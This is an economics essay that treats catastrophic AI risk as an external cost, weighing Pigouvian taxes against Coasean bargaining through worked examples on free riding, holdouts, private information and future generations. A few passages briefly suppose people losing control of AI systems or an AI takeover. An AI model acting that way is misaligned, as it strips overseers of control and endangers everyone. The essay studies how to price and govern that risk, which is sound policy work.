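# Coasean Bargaining and Pigouvian Taxation as Remedies for AI Risk

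## What makes AI risk an external cost, and what did Pigou and Coase propose?

An externality, or external cost, is a cost of an activity that falls on people who take no part in the decision and are not compensated. The usual example is a factory whose smoke dirties a whole town. The owner pays for coal, wages and machinery but not for the damage from the smoke, so he makes more of it than he would if he had to pay the town's laundry and doctors' bills.

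Economists have two classic remedies for external costs. Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), proposed that the state tax the activities that cause them. Economists now call a tax equal to the external cost of one more unit of the activity a Pigouvian tax. Ronald Coase, in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), observed that a factory owner and the neighbours might also strike a private deal over how much smoke there will be and who pays whom, which is known as Coasean bargaining.

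AI developers also impose external costs, on a larger scale. A company that trains or releases a powerful model may slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe, and nearly all the victims would be neither owners nor customers of the company. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists catastrophic risk among the social costs that AI firms impose and do not pay for, alongside the loss of private data and harms in hiring, lending, healthcare and education. The catastrophic risks it describes are that people lose control of AI systems or that somebody uses one to cause severe harm. Firms may even profit from the activity that does the damage, because releasing a powerful model serves both well-meaning and malicious users.

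The likelihood of these harms is a matter of judgment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in rounds and reconsiders after seeing the group's replies. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if business goes on as usual. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the same scale, so the term includes outcomes far less severe than extinction. The experts held general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies (governments, regulators, standards bodies) primarily responsible for most of the risks.

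### Pigou's gap and the tax that closes it

Pigou compared the private and social net products of an investment, though he did not use the word "externality". The private net product is what one more unit of resources yields to the person who invests it, and the social net product is what the same unit yields to everybody, counting both gains and losses. Investors consider only the private net product. Their self-interest does no harm to the total when the two are equal, but when they differ, investors put too much into some things and too little into others. The blog Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I* traces the idea to the "external economies" of Alfred Marshall, whose *Principles of Economics* appeared in 1890.

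In Pigou's account, a gap between private and social returns opens when one person provides a paid service to another and also helps or harms third parties, who can't be charged for the benefit or compensated for the harm. A landowner preserves game, and his rabbits overrun the next farm. Someone builds a factory in a residential area and spoils it for the neighbours. Motorists wear out roads that other people maintain. Another of his cases is much closer to AI risk. English financiers lend to a foreign government, the loan makes possible a war that would not otherwise have happened, and Englishmen in general grow poorer. The lenders did not intend a war, but they took a profitable step that made a disaster possible, and other people bore most of the loss. Pigou wanted that loss deducted from the interest the financiers earned, and he thought the social return on such a loan might well be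 negative.

An activity can also benefit people who don't pay for it. A lighthouse guides ships whose owners pay no toll. Pigou considered scientific research the most important case because it often leads to discoveries of great practical use, and the researcher collects little of their value. AI development surely creates both uncharged benefits and uncharged risks, so a full account would weigh them against each other.

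Private contracts alone cannot correct a harm that falls on someone outside the contract. A landlord and a tenant can settle a problem between them by rewriting the lease, but a factory owner and his customers can rewrite their agreement without helping the neighbour. Pigou therefore turned to the state, which can discourage an investment with a tax or encourage it with a subsidy (he called it a "bounty").

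The economist Sebastian Galiani illustrates the tax with a numerical example in *AI at Your Side*, an essay on Coase. A rancher's steers trample a neighbour's crops. Each steer sells for $300 and does $100 of damage. Each one also costs more to raise than the one before, because the rancher uses his best pasture first.

| Steer | Cost to the rancher | Cost including crop damage | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
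| 1st | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| 2nd | $150 | $250 | $300 |
| 3rd | $200 | $300 | $300 |
| 4th | $250 | $350 | $300 |
| 5th | $300 | $400 | $300 |

Without a tax, the rancher keeps five steers, since the fifth just covers its own cost. Counting the crops, only three are worth raising. The crop damage exceeds the rancher's profit by $50 on the fourth steer and by $100 on the fifth, a total waste of $150. A tax of $100 a steer raises the rancher's costs from those in the second column to those in the third, so he stops at three without being told how many to keep. The tax is appealing because the government needs to know the damage but can leave the rest to the rancher, who knows his own business best.

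With cattle the damage is regular, and a tax per head works well enough. A catastrophe from AI may never happen at all, and here the timing of the charge matters. An ex-ante tax falls due before any harm, on the harm expected:

tax = added probability of the harm × size of the harm

If an activity adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 billion accident, the ex-ante tax is $5 million, payable whether or not the accident happens. An ex-post tax is due after the harm and equals the damage, so the payer owes nothing in 999 cases out of a thousand and $5 billion in the other. Legal liability for damages works the same way, except that the money goes to the victims instead of the treasury. On average, the payer owes $5 million under either rule and has the same reason to be careful. This equivalence weakens if the payer does not have $5 billion, and fails completely if the accident leaves nobody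 to collect the money.

Pigou's own examples include charges made before harm occurs and charges made after it. Alcohol taxes, the British petrol duty and the motor-car licence all applied before any particular harm. The National Insurance Act of his day came closer to charging after the harm. If a district had an exceptionally high rate of sickness, employers, local authorities or water companies could have to pay the extra expense if their neglect was shown to have caused it. Pigou also thought that charges were not always enough. Where many private interests affect one another, as in the layout of a town, he wanted an authority with power to limit building directly.

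### Coase's cattle

Coase opened his article by attacking the way economists framed the problem. They asked how to restrain A from harming B. He argued that the problem is reciprocal, because protecting B harms A. If a rancher's cattle stray and destroy a neighbor's corn, keeping fewer cattle means more corn but less meat, so the question is which is worth more.

He worked the point out with a farmer and a cattle-raiser on neighbouring land with no fence between them. The crop sells at $1 a ton. A fence would cost $9 a year. The loss grows faster than the herd:

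| Steers in the herd | Tons of crop lost in a year | Extra loss from the last steer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 |

If the law makes the rancher pay for damaged crops, a third steer costs him $3 in damages plus its feed and labour, and he keeps it only if the extra meat is worth more than that total. With four steers he would owe $10 in damages, so he would rather build the fence for $9.

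If the law instead lets cattle roam and the rancher owes nothing, the farmer can offer to pay him to keep fewer steers. With three steers, the farmer loses $6 a year, so he would pay up to $3 to have the herd cut to two, up to $5 to have it cut to one, and up to $6 to have it removed. A rancher who keeps the third steer therefore turns down $3. Refusing $3 leaves him as much worse off as having to pay $3, so the third steer again costs him $3 beyond feed and labour, and he makes the same decision as before.

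Coase gave no figure for the meat, so suppose the third steer earns $2 before subtracting the $3 of crops it destroys. A liable rancher would lose $1 on it and so would not keep it. A rancher who is not liable would give it up for anything above $2, and the farmer would pay anything below $3, so they would settle on a price in between. The herd has two steers under either rule. If the third steer earned $4, the herd would have three under both. The law determines who pays whom, and so who ends up richer, but does not affect the size of the herd.

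Coase acknowledged that a rancher might threaten to keep more cattle than he wants to extract a larger payment, and that a liable rancher's neighbour might plant crops only to be paid for abandoning them. He treated these manoeuvres as preliminary to a deal and thought they would not change the final outcome. That is reasonable for two farmers who will be neighbours for decades, but less reassuring if the public were to pay AI companies not to build something, since the payment would give other companies a reason to start building it.

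Another example shows why Coase insisted that the harm is reciprocal. A field yields a crop worth $12 and costs $10 to cultivate, so the farmer gains $2. The herd grows until it destroys $3 of the crop each year, and the rancher has to compensate the farmer. The rancher would pay anything under $3 for the farmer to leave the field uncultivated, and the farmer would accept anything over $2, so both can gain from a deal. The cheapest way to avoid the damage is for the farmer, who is the victim, to stop cultivating the field, and a regulator who considered only the cattle would miss that option.

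Robert Ellickson, a legal scholar who studied how landowners in Shasta County, California, settle disputes over stray livestock, states the Coase theorem in its strongest form: when transaction costs are zero, a change in the liability rule does not affect how resources are allocated. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the parties, learning what they want, reaching a deal and enforcing it. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), Coase called the theorem "infamous" and credited the economist George Stigler with naming and formulating it.

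### What changes when deals cost money

Galiani then adds a $200 cost of reaching an agreement to his example. If the rancher is liable, he still cuts the herd to three, because he owes the $100 per steer whether or not he bargains with the farmer. If he is not liable, only a bargain can shrink the herd, but it would save $150 and cost $200, so the herd stays at five.

So the legal rule now determines the size of the herd, though it made no difference when bargaining was free. This was the situation that interested Coase, who called the assumption of free transactions "very unrealistic" in the article. He listed what a deal involves: discovering whom to deal with, telling them that you want to deal and on what terms, negotiating, drawing up the contract, and checking that the other side keeps to it. When those costs exceed the gain from rearranging rights, the parties leave the rights where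 the law put them, even if a different arrangement would have produced more.

Three decades later, Coase described the theorem as a "stepping stone" to the study of economies with transaction costs. He thought it was useful because it undermined the Pigouvian argument on its own assumptions. Standard theory took transaction costs to be zero, and in that case no tax is needed. Galiani quotes a 1988 remark in which Coase called the world of zero transaction costs "one which I was hoping to persuade economists to leave".

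Coase also objected to the tax for a reason that holds even when bargaining is impossible. A factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year. A device that removes the smoke costs $90 a year, but the neighbours could avoid the harm by making adjustments that cost them $40. If the factory is taxed $100, the owner will buy the device because it costs less than the tax, and society will spend $90 to prevent harm that could have been avoided for $40. To set the tax properly, an official would have to know everybody's cheapest response, and Coase could not imagine how anyone would collect that information.

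Coase's argument does not imply that governments should stay out, though people often cite him for that view. He wanted to compare arrangements that actually exist, all of which are costly. The parties can bargain. One firm can buy all the affected land and settle the conflict by managerial decision. The government can regulate, which he thought it might do more cheaply than any private body, or quite badly, since officials make mistakes, face political pressure and have no competitors. People can also do nothing, which he expected to be right fairly often, whenever the cure costs more than the harm. He thought regulation was particularly likely to help when many people suffer the harm, as with smoke, because handling it through the market or a firm may then be expensive.

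That description fits AI risk rather well. Where the law lets a developer release a model without paying for the risk it adds, the public is in the position of the farmer with no right to damages, and must either pay the developer for restraint or bear the risk. Paying for restraint would take a contract among at least hundreds of millions of people, many of whom would wait for others to pay (free riders) or withhold their consent for a better price (holdouts). *adam smith meets ai doomers*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, applies Coase's vocabulary to AI and adds two difficulties that are absent from the cattle example. The parties may not know which AI systems are dangerous, and by the post's guess this lack of information makes up most of the transaction costs. An AI takeover could also destroy the governments that enforce property rights and contracts.

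The problem is reciprocal for AI too. If governments hold a developer back, the people who would have gained from its model lose out, and some of them may be patients. A September 2026 opinion piece in The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, compares AI with Pigou's factory and predicts that AI's biggest gains will come in science and medicine. It also points out that people could see the factory's smoke, trace it to the chimney and eventually put a price on the damage, whereas the full social cost of AI may become known only after deployment.

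### "The developers would die too"

One objection is that the risk of human extinction from AI is not an externality at all. A factory owner can avoid the factory's pollution by living upwind, but an AI system that kills everyone also kills the people who built it, their families and their shareholders. Because developers bear this risk themselves, a rational, well-informed developer has a strong incentive to avoid it. On this view, recklessness comes from ignorance, and the remedy is research into how AI systems behave, not a tax.

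The premise is true, but the conclusion requires developers to bear at least a large part of the cost, and a rough calculation with illustrative figures shows how little they bear. Suppose that one model adds 0.1% to the chance that all 340 million people in the United States die. Each life is valued at $10 million, a round number for the value of a statistical life, which regulators use to value small reductions in the risk of death. The developer has 10,000 staff and would lose its entire market value of $1 trillion in the catastrophe.

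| | All Americans | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 340 million | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths at 0.1% | 340,000 | 10 |
| Expected deaths valued at $10 million each | $3.4 trillion | $100 million |
| Expected loss of company value | (not counted) | $1 billion |
| Total expected loss | $3.4 trillion | $1.1 billion |

The developer bears about one dollar in every 3,100 of the loss. If it expects to earn $5 billion from the release, it comes out well ahead by its own calculation, even after counting the deaths of all its employees and the loss of the firm. The rest of the country takes on an expected loss hundreds of times larger than the profit.

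Different figures change the totals a great deal and the conclusion much less. Cutting the probability tenfold, to 0.01%, gives an expected loss of $340 billion for the country and $110 million for the developer, whose share stays the same because the probability multiplies both. The probability therefore matters enormously for the size of any tax but has no bearing on whether the cost is external. At the original probability, valuing a life at $1 million instead of $10 million lowers the expected national loss to $340 billion and the developer's to $1.01 billion, so the developer bears about one dollar in 340. A company worth $10 trillion gives almost the same ratio. Counting the whole world lowers the developer's share, since 8 billion people at $10 million each bring the expected loss to $80 trillion, though regulators in poorer countries would use lower values. The sum leaves out people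 not yet born and any good the model does for those who do not pay for it. The external part would vanish only if the firm and its staff were worth about as much as everyone else's lives put together, which is $3,400 trillion at $10 million each.

A Pigouvian tax on this release would be nearly $3.4 trillion, more than three times what the company is worth. By this arithmetic, the release would still be worth the risk if the model brought society more than $3.4 trillion of benefit. Economists disagree, though, about whether to value a catastrophe by multiplying the value of one life by the number of lives lost.

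The LessWrong post raises the question of why a chief executive, who makes the company's decisions and has only one life, would keep going if he values survival and thinks the danger is near. The money may outweigh a small risk. Suppose he values his own life at $1 billion, a hundred times the regulators' figure. Avoiding a 0.1% risk of death is then worth $1 million to him, much less than the fortune he may make. This explanation weakens as the probability rises. At 10%, the same rule gives $100 million, but the rule starts to fail because it comes from the prices people put on small risks, and few people would accept a large chance of death at the same rate. A developer who really believed he had a 50% chance of dying would presumably stop, or would need some other reason to continue.

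AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, describes how such a person reasons. She has to choose between deploying the largest model so far and trying to call the project off. She believes that models become a threat to humanity at some scale, and thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. She values the future of humanity a lot, but not ten times more than her career, which calling off the project would badly damage. She deploys because most of the harm from extinction would fall on others, not because she misjudges the risk or bears ill will. The page also describes a customer who picks a $100 AI lawyer over a $10,000 human one, despite believing that such systems are gradually disempowering humanity, because one purchase adds so little to the problem.

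A developer has a further reason to go ahead if she expects others to do so anyway. David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this mathematically as a race between two players to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do). Each player counts his own ruin in full, as a loss of D, but he loses D if the system goes wrong whether he or his rival deploys first. D therefore cancels when he compares the two outcomes, leaving only the prize for winning. As a result, a larger catastrophe doesn't slow the race, and it widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which both players rush to deploy something with a negative expected value. Even a player who does weigh D leaves out his rival's loss, so he counts only half of the 2D that ruin would take from them together.

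The cancellation depends on strong assumptions: the winner takes practically everything, the loser gets next to nothing, and a rival's failure is as likely and as deadly as one's own. A developer who thought his rival more careful than himself would have a reason to wait. Tan's result also applies only to a race already under way. He cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which the players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can hold once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Not everyone who fears extinction from AI finds this kind of explanation convincing. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a companion page to a book on the danger, describes the same incentives for an OpenAI researcher who expects the world to end whether or not she works there and can earn a six- or seven-figure salary. It then says that this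 sort of account is "somewhat overdoing things".

Developers' behavior offers some evidence for the externality argument. People who doubt the argument have proposed a test. If companies would prefer everyone to slow down, and race only because their rivals do, they should lobby for rules that bind the whole industry even while they race. For a long time the doubters could say that no such lobbying was going on. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asks for independent safety evaluators, common standards across companies and international cooperation. The National reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have also backed calls for more oversight, and offers the externality as one explanation, since common rules spare any single company from being the only one to hold back. These calls are what the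 argument predicts, but they are weak evidence, because calling for rules requires little of a company, and an established company may also like rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

Ignorance is also a problem, since developers may well think their models are safer than they are. But AI risk can be an external cost even when nobody is mistaken about its size. The developer in the table, for example, knows the exact risk and still releases the model.

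## Why can the public and future generations not bargain with AI developers?

If a developer knowingly releases a dangerous model because most of the danger falls on others, those others could offer it money to stop, as Coase's farmer pays the rancher. Such an offer succeeds only under certain conditions. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, give a modern list: the law defines property rights and enforces them perfectly, the parties have complete information, and negotiation costs nothing. AI risk meets none of these conditions. When they do hold, voluntary bargaining should produce an efficient outcome, one that leaves no possible gain unclaimed, but economists dispute even that. Medema (2020), who surveyed the literature on the theorem, notes that some economists accept versions of it that others consider demonstrably false.

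### A right that nobody holds

Two people can't trade a right until the law has settled which of them has it. Jeffrey Wernick quotes Coase to this effect in *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards* and applies the point to personal data. People have no general property title in data about themselves, so AI companies pay nothing for it, and people have nothing to sell and no grounds to sue.

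People can usually sue a company for injuring them, but not for slightly raising their risk of death. In Metro-North v. Buckley (1997), a railway worker whose employer had exposed him to asbestos sued over his fear of cancer, and the US Supreme Court refused him damages because he had no symptoms. A person who bears an extra 0.1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is in a weaker position than Buckley, who could at least show that he had been physically exposed to asbestos.

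The public could try to bargain from the current legal default, under which a developer may do whatever no rule forbids. But it can't buy a developer's freedom to release a model the way it could buy a field. Every other developer has the same freedom, so paying one of them not to release a model leaves the rest free to release theirs.

Wernick would have legislators create the missing rights and courts set the prices. He treats the cost of dealing with millions of small claimants as a practical problem that intermediaries can solve, as collecting societies do for musicians whose songs earn tiny sums in thousands of places. This is plausible for data, because data is taken every day, its owners are alive to complain, and a court can correct a bad price the next year. With a catastrophe, courts would have no similar series of small cases to learn from.

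### What one payment buys

Suppose a developer would drop a project for $100 billion, and the project adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that everyone in the United States dies. Split among 340 million people, the payment would be about $294 each. Regulators value a life at $10 million, so avoiding the risk is worth $10,000 to each person, 34 times their share of the payment.

Yet a person who thinks only of himself won't pay. His $294 covers about three billionths of the price. If the others pay, the deal goes through without him, and if they don't, his money won't save it. Even if his contribution raised the chance of a deal in proportion to its size, the increase would be worth $10,000 divided by 340 million to him, or about three thousandths of a cent. Someone who cared about every other American as much as himself would pay, because the same increase is worth $10,000 when he counts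 the benefit to everyone, but few people are that generous.

Organizers could promise refunds if the total fell short, as crowdfunding sites do. People would then not fear wasting their money, but they would still be tempted to let others pay. If the deal required $294 from each of the 340 million people, everyone would have good reason to contribute, but a single refusal would end it, and some of those people are babies who cannot pay. So the organizers would have to ask for more than $294. At $400 each, 250 million payers are enough, and the other 90 million people can pay nothing. A payment then makes a difference only if exactly 249,999,999 other people pay.

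Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, modeled this difficulty formally. They argued that truly voluntary bargaining has two stages. Each person first decides alone whether to take part, and then only those who take part bargain with one another. Earlier treatments had skipped the first stage.

A small example shows how their game works. A flood wall costs $15 and is worth $10 to each household behind it. One household won't build it alone, but any two or more that meet will build it and split the cost, and the wall protects everyone whether or not they paid. With three households, suppose each joins half the time. Joining gains a household $2.50 if exactly one of the others joins, because the wall would not exist without it. If both others join, joining costs it $5 for a wall it would have had anyway. The chance of one other is 50% and of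 both others 25%, so the expected gain and loss are each $1.25, and no household has a reason to change its habit. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

| Households behind the wall | Total value of the wall | Chance that anyone builds it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 | 100% |
| 3 | $30 | 50% |
| 4 | $40 | 37% |
| 6 | $60 | 28% |
| Very many | Very large | 19% |

As the number of households grows, the wall becomes more valuable but less likely to be built. Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, similarly summarizes Dixit and Olson's result as showing that when people randomize like this, the probability of an efficient outcome falls as their number grows.

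The game also has better outcomes. In one, exactly two households join, the rest stay at home, and the wall gets built. Dixit and Olson found outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but very small transaction costs were enough to upset the efficient one. In the AI example, a group of just over 10 million people would have enough at stake to pay the whole $100 billion, at almost $10,000 each. But everyone would prefer to be among the other 330 million, who would pay nothing.

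Ellingsen and Paltseva set out two answers from the theorem's defenders. The first is that the flood wall example breaks the theorem's own conditions, because the wall's builders can't keep any household from benefiting and so lack a proper property right. The second is that sensible players ought to find the game's efficient outcomes. Ellingsen and Paltseva reply with a case in which owners can shut others out. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good one costs $32 and is worth $24 to each family, and a poor one costs $25 and is worth $20 to each. If they buy the good one together, each gains $8. But if one family refuses to take part, the other does best to buy the poor cable alone and sell access to it for $10. The family that refused then gains $10 and the buyer gains $5. Each family therefore wants to be the one that refuses, and they never get the better cable. The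 first answer doesn't help with AI anyway, because AI risk breaks the same condition as the flood wall. Safety from extinction can't be withheld from people who haven't paid for it.

Okada (2022), in *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities*, reaches a more hopeful result than Dixit and Olson. In his model the players renegotiate any contract that some of them have stayed out of, and if the talks are unlikely to break off, there is an efficient equilibrium in which everyone joins at once. This result requires that the players can still change the outcome while they negotiate. Releasing an AI model removes that possibility, particularly if anyone can download the model and keep a copy. Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, had people play Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory, and the outcome fell short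 of full efficiency, which gives some support to the more pessimistic view.

Preparing to negotiate also costs money, which the parties must spend before they know whether they will agree. *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2001) shows that they can't solve this problem by further bargaining. If one side would rather not negotiate than pay for lawyers, the other could offer to pay, but they would then have to negotiate that offer, which has its own upfront costs.

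### If everyone had to consent

If the public held the right instead, no developer could release a risky model unless every person it endangers agreed. Suppose a model that passes the economists' test would earn its developer $100 billion and add a one in 100,000 risk of death. At the regulators' figure, that risk costs each American $100, or $34 billion in total. The developer could pay everyone $200, twice what the risk costs them, and still keep $32 billion.

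But the developer needs every signature. The last person to sign can demand any share of that $32 billion, so everyone has a reason to wait. Some people will refuse on principle, and others will never read the offer. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of not signing, about 340 people won't sign, and the chance that everyone does is less than one in 10<sup>147</sup>. The developer then can't release the model, even though the release could have made all 340 million people better off.

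So whoever holds the right at the start gets their way. If developers are free to release, they release models that do more harm than good, because free riders won't pay them to stop. If everyone must consent, holdouts block models whose benefits far exceed their harms. In Coase's example of two farmers, the herd was the same size whichever farmer held the right. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, argues more generally that when people have private information, the success of voluntary bargaining over public goods is closely tied to the structure of property rights.

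### What people keep to themselves

The argument so far has assumed that everyone knows what the deal is worth to everyone else. Without that knowledge, even two people can fail to agree. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a seller with one object and one possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to himself but only the range of what it might be worth to the other. The paper looks for a bargaining procedure in which each side does best by being honest, neither expects to lose by taking part, and the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. It proves that if the two ranges overlap, no such procedure exists unless an outsider puts in money.

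Both sides have reason to misstate what the good is worth to them. A seller who would take $40 does better by holding out for more, at some risk of losing the sale, and the buyer understates for the same reason. The rewards needed to make both of them honest add up to more than the trade is worth.

Suppose a buyer and a seller each value an object at somewhere between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely. Each names a price in secret, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of his value plus $25, and the buyer offers two thirds of his plus $8.33. If the object is worth $40 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, the seller asks $51.67, the buyer offers $48.33, and they miss a trade that would have gained them $20. They trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed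 that no other procedure yields a higher expected gain in this case. The procedure loses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the less valuable ones, so it keeps 84% of the possible gain. For every worthwhile trade to take place, an outsider would have to contribute $16.67 per negotiation, which equals the average gain if every such trade took place.

Private information therefore does moderate damage to bargaining between two parties, and sometimes none. If everyone knows that the buyer values the object more than the seller does, the two can trade at a fixed price between the ranges of their possible values. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, also found that efficient trade is possible under other assumptions about preferences, particularly if people want more of the object as they grow richer and private information doesn't affect their preferences too strongly.

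An AI developer and a single buyer acting for the public would probably struggle to agree on a price. At $10 million a life, $100 billion is a fair price for removing a risk of death of about 0.003% for every American. People who think a model is harmless will put the risk below that figure, while people who think it might kill everyone will put it above. The developer knows the most about the model, and only the developer knows the lowest payment it would accept to drop the project.

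Private information does more damage to bargaining when there are many parties. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person's gain or loss is private and independent of the others'. As the number of people grows, the probability of an efficient "yes" goes to zero. In one example, this happens even though everyone knows that "yes" is the efficient answer.

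Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, uses a polluting plant to explain why such bargaining can fail in large groups. For example, a plant might earn $60 per resident of a town where half the residents suffer $100 of harm from the smoke and half suffer none. Running it would then gain the town an average of $10 per resident. Every resident has a veto, and those who suffer won't accept less than $100. Those who don't suffer can claim that they do and ask for $100 as well. In a village of three, a false claim might close the plant and lose the liar his payment, but in a city of a million it has almost no effect on the decision, so the liar risks almost nothing. The owner must then offer everyone $100 while earning only $60 per resident, so the plant stays shut.

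Voluntary bargaining still fails in large groups when each person's information is related to other people's. *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) considers people who know a good deal about their neighbours and little about strangers, and a procedure that ignores names and uses only what people report. In large groups, people who would gain from a change understate the gain to avoid paying for it, and people who would lose exaggerate the loss. Either the status quo stays in place or somebody coerces at least some of the group.

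Lehrer and Neeman use American oil as an example of failed bargaining. When many landowners drill into one field, each races to pump before the others, though all of them would make more money if they unitized the field, that is, ran it as a unit. Lehrer and Neeman cite research showing that in 1975, more than a century after petroleum was first discovered in the United States, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were not completely unitized, despite general agreement that unitizing was efficient. Those owners were far fewer than the people an AI model endangers, and they were bargaining over money. If bargaining over AI fails, the status quo will remain, which is mostly that developers may release what they like.

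Pesendorfer himself found a solution, which works because opinions about pollution are seldom independent. When scientists report that a chemical destroys the ozone layer, people everywhere revise their views together, and presumably the same would happen with AI. A mediator can therefore pay those who report harm only if everybody reports it. Someone who suffers no harm thinks it unlikely that everyone else does, so a false claim is unlikely to earn him anything. With many people, this scheme allows the plant to run whenever it should.

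The scheme has an obvious weakness when applied to 340 million people, who would almost never all report the same thing. The payment for unanimous reports would therefore have to be enormous for the offer to be worth anything beforehand. Pesendorfer lets the mediator borrow to cover such swings, which means that a government stands behind the scheme. Lehrer and Neeman also doubt that any mediator could know how each person's beliefs about others relate to his own preferences, and schemes that exploit correlation need that knowledge.

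### A contract for restraint

Even if the public somehow raised the $100 billion and the developer accepted it, other companies would then know what a dangerous project is worth. If it costs $10 billion to bring a project to the point where it frightens people, anyone who can borrow that much has reason to start one and wait for an offer. After 34 payments, the public would have spent the entire $3.4 trillion that avoiding the original risk was worth to it, and another company could still start a project. A government could ban new projects, but then it could have banned the first one without paying. A tax avoids this problem because newcomers would have to pay it too.

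Something similar happened under the Kyoto Protocol, which let factories making a refrigerant earn carbon credits for destroying a by-product, the potent greenhouse gas HFC-23. The credits were worth so much more than the cost of destruction that critics accused some factories of making extra refrigerant to have more waste gas to destroy. The European Union stopped accepting those credits in 2013.

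A bargain also works only if the developer keeps its word, and the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent here. If the developer took the money, carried on in secret and got caught, a court could order repayment. But if the secret project killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case, so the contract would carry no penalty for the outcome it was meant to prevent. A promise of compensation would be just as worthless, because the developer could pledge $10 million to the family of every victim of an extinction and never have to pay.

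After a less extreme disaster, someone could still sue, but there might be no working court and no company able to pay. The buyers would therefore have to enforce the bargain before any harm occurred. They could, for example, pay $10 billion a year for ten years and release each instalment only after inspectors had checked the company's computers. This would give the developer a reason to keep the bargain as long as it valued the next instalment more than the project. But the inspectors would need legal powers to enter and search, which private buyers don't have.

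### People not yet born

Future generations can't take part in bargaining. They can't sign a contract or threaten not to, and they have no money. Hauser (2025), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, names three features of such problems: people alive now make the decisions while later people bear most of the results, later people can't return a favour, and the problem is usually global. One of the main reasons people cooperate is that they expect to need each other later, but people alive in 2200 can't reward or punish a developer for what it does in 2026.

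Generations overlap, and Hauser mentions theoretical work in which, under strong assumptions, self-interest alone keeps a chain of generations cooperating. Experimental support is more limited. He also reports that people often give up some of their own money for those who come after them, but that a minority refuse and can undo what the others have saved. Voting is one remedy researchers have tested. It binds the minority, so it relies on compulsion, which voluntary bargaining excludes.

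A government could make later generations pay by borrowing the $100 billion for 30 years, which would leave part of the repayment to taxpayers who are now children or not yet born. They would probably approve of the spending if the risk was real, but they would have had no say if it wasn't.

Unlike most effects of climate change, extinction would prevent future people from ever existing. Philosophers disagree about whether this would harm them, since nobody's life would go worse. Some count every happy life that is prevented as a loss, which makes extinction vastly worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, while others give these lives no weight. Bargaining couldn't settle the question even if everything else about it worked, because a deal reflects only what its parties want, and these people can never take part.

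### Trustees

The state is the obvious candidate to act for parties who are absent or scattered, and a developer would then bargain with one party instead of 340 million. It can end free riding by collecting the $294 as a tax, and Dixit and Olson outlined a form of coercion that restores the efficient outcome. The state can also stop one holdout from blocking everyone else, and it has courts and inspectors.

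The state can't supply the missing information, however, because officials would still have to guess how much people fear the model and how little the developer would accept. The US government also represents only about 4% of the world's people, while a model that might kill everyone endangers the rest too. Officials face the political pressure that Coase warned of as well. Wernick quotes George Stigler's 1971 claim that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them, and concludes that AI safety regulation cannot escape this. That is too sweeping, since some regulators do hurt the industries they supervise, but the danger is greater when the beneficiaries of regulation are scattered or unborn and the industry is concentrated.

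Wales has given future people a representative. Under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, Welsh ministers and other public bodies must pursue long-term goals, and a Future Generations Commissioner advises them, reviews their conduct and makes recommendations. The ministers and public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless they have a good reason not to. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a relief road for the M4 motorway, and the Welsh government dropped the plan in 2019. The first minister cited cost and environmental damage, so it's unclear how much her opposition mattered.

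A commissioner of this kind asks how decisions will affect people in 2100 and forces officials to answer in public. She can't veto a project, consent on behalf of the unborn or spend their money. The Act binds public bodies in Wales and places no duty on a private AI company in California. The office also depends on the goodwill of people now alive. For example, Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and did not replace him when his term ended in 2006.

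A trustee who neglects a child's money may have to face the child in court ten years later, but a trustee for the unborn has usually died by the time the beneficiaries can complain. A government could give these trustees the power to delay risky projects. That would do more for future people than any right to bargain in their name, but it would amount to regulation.

### "You can't buy the right to risk my life"

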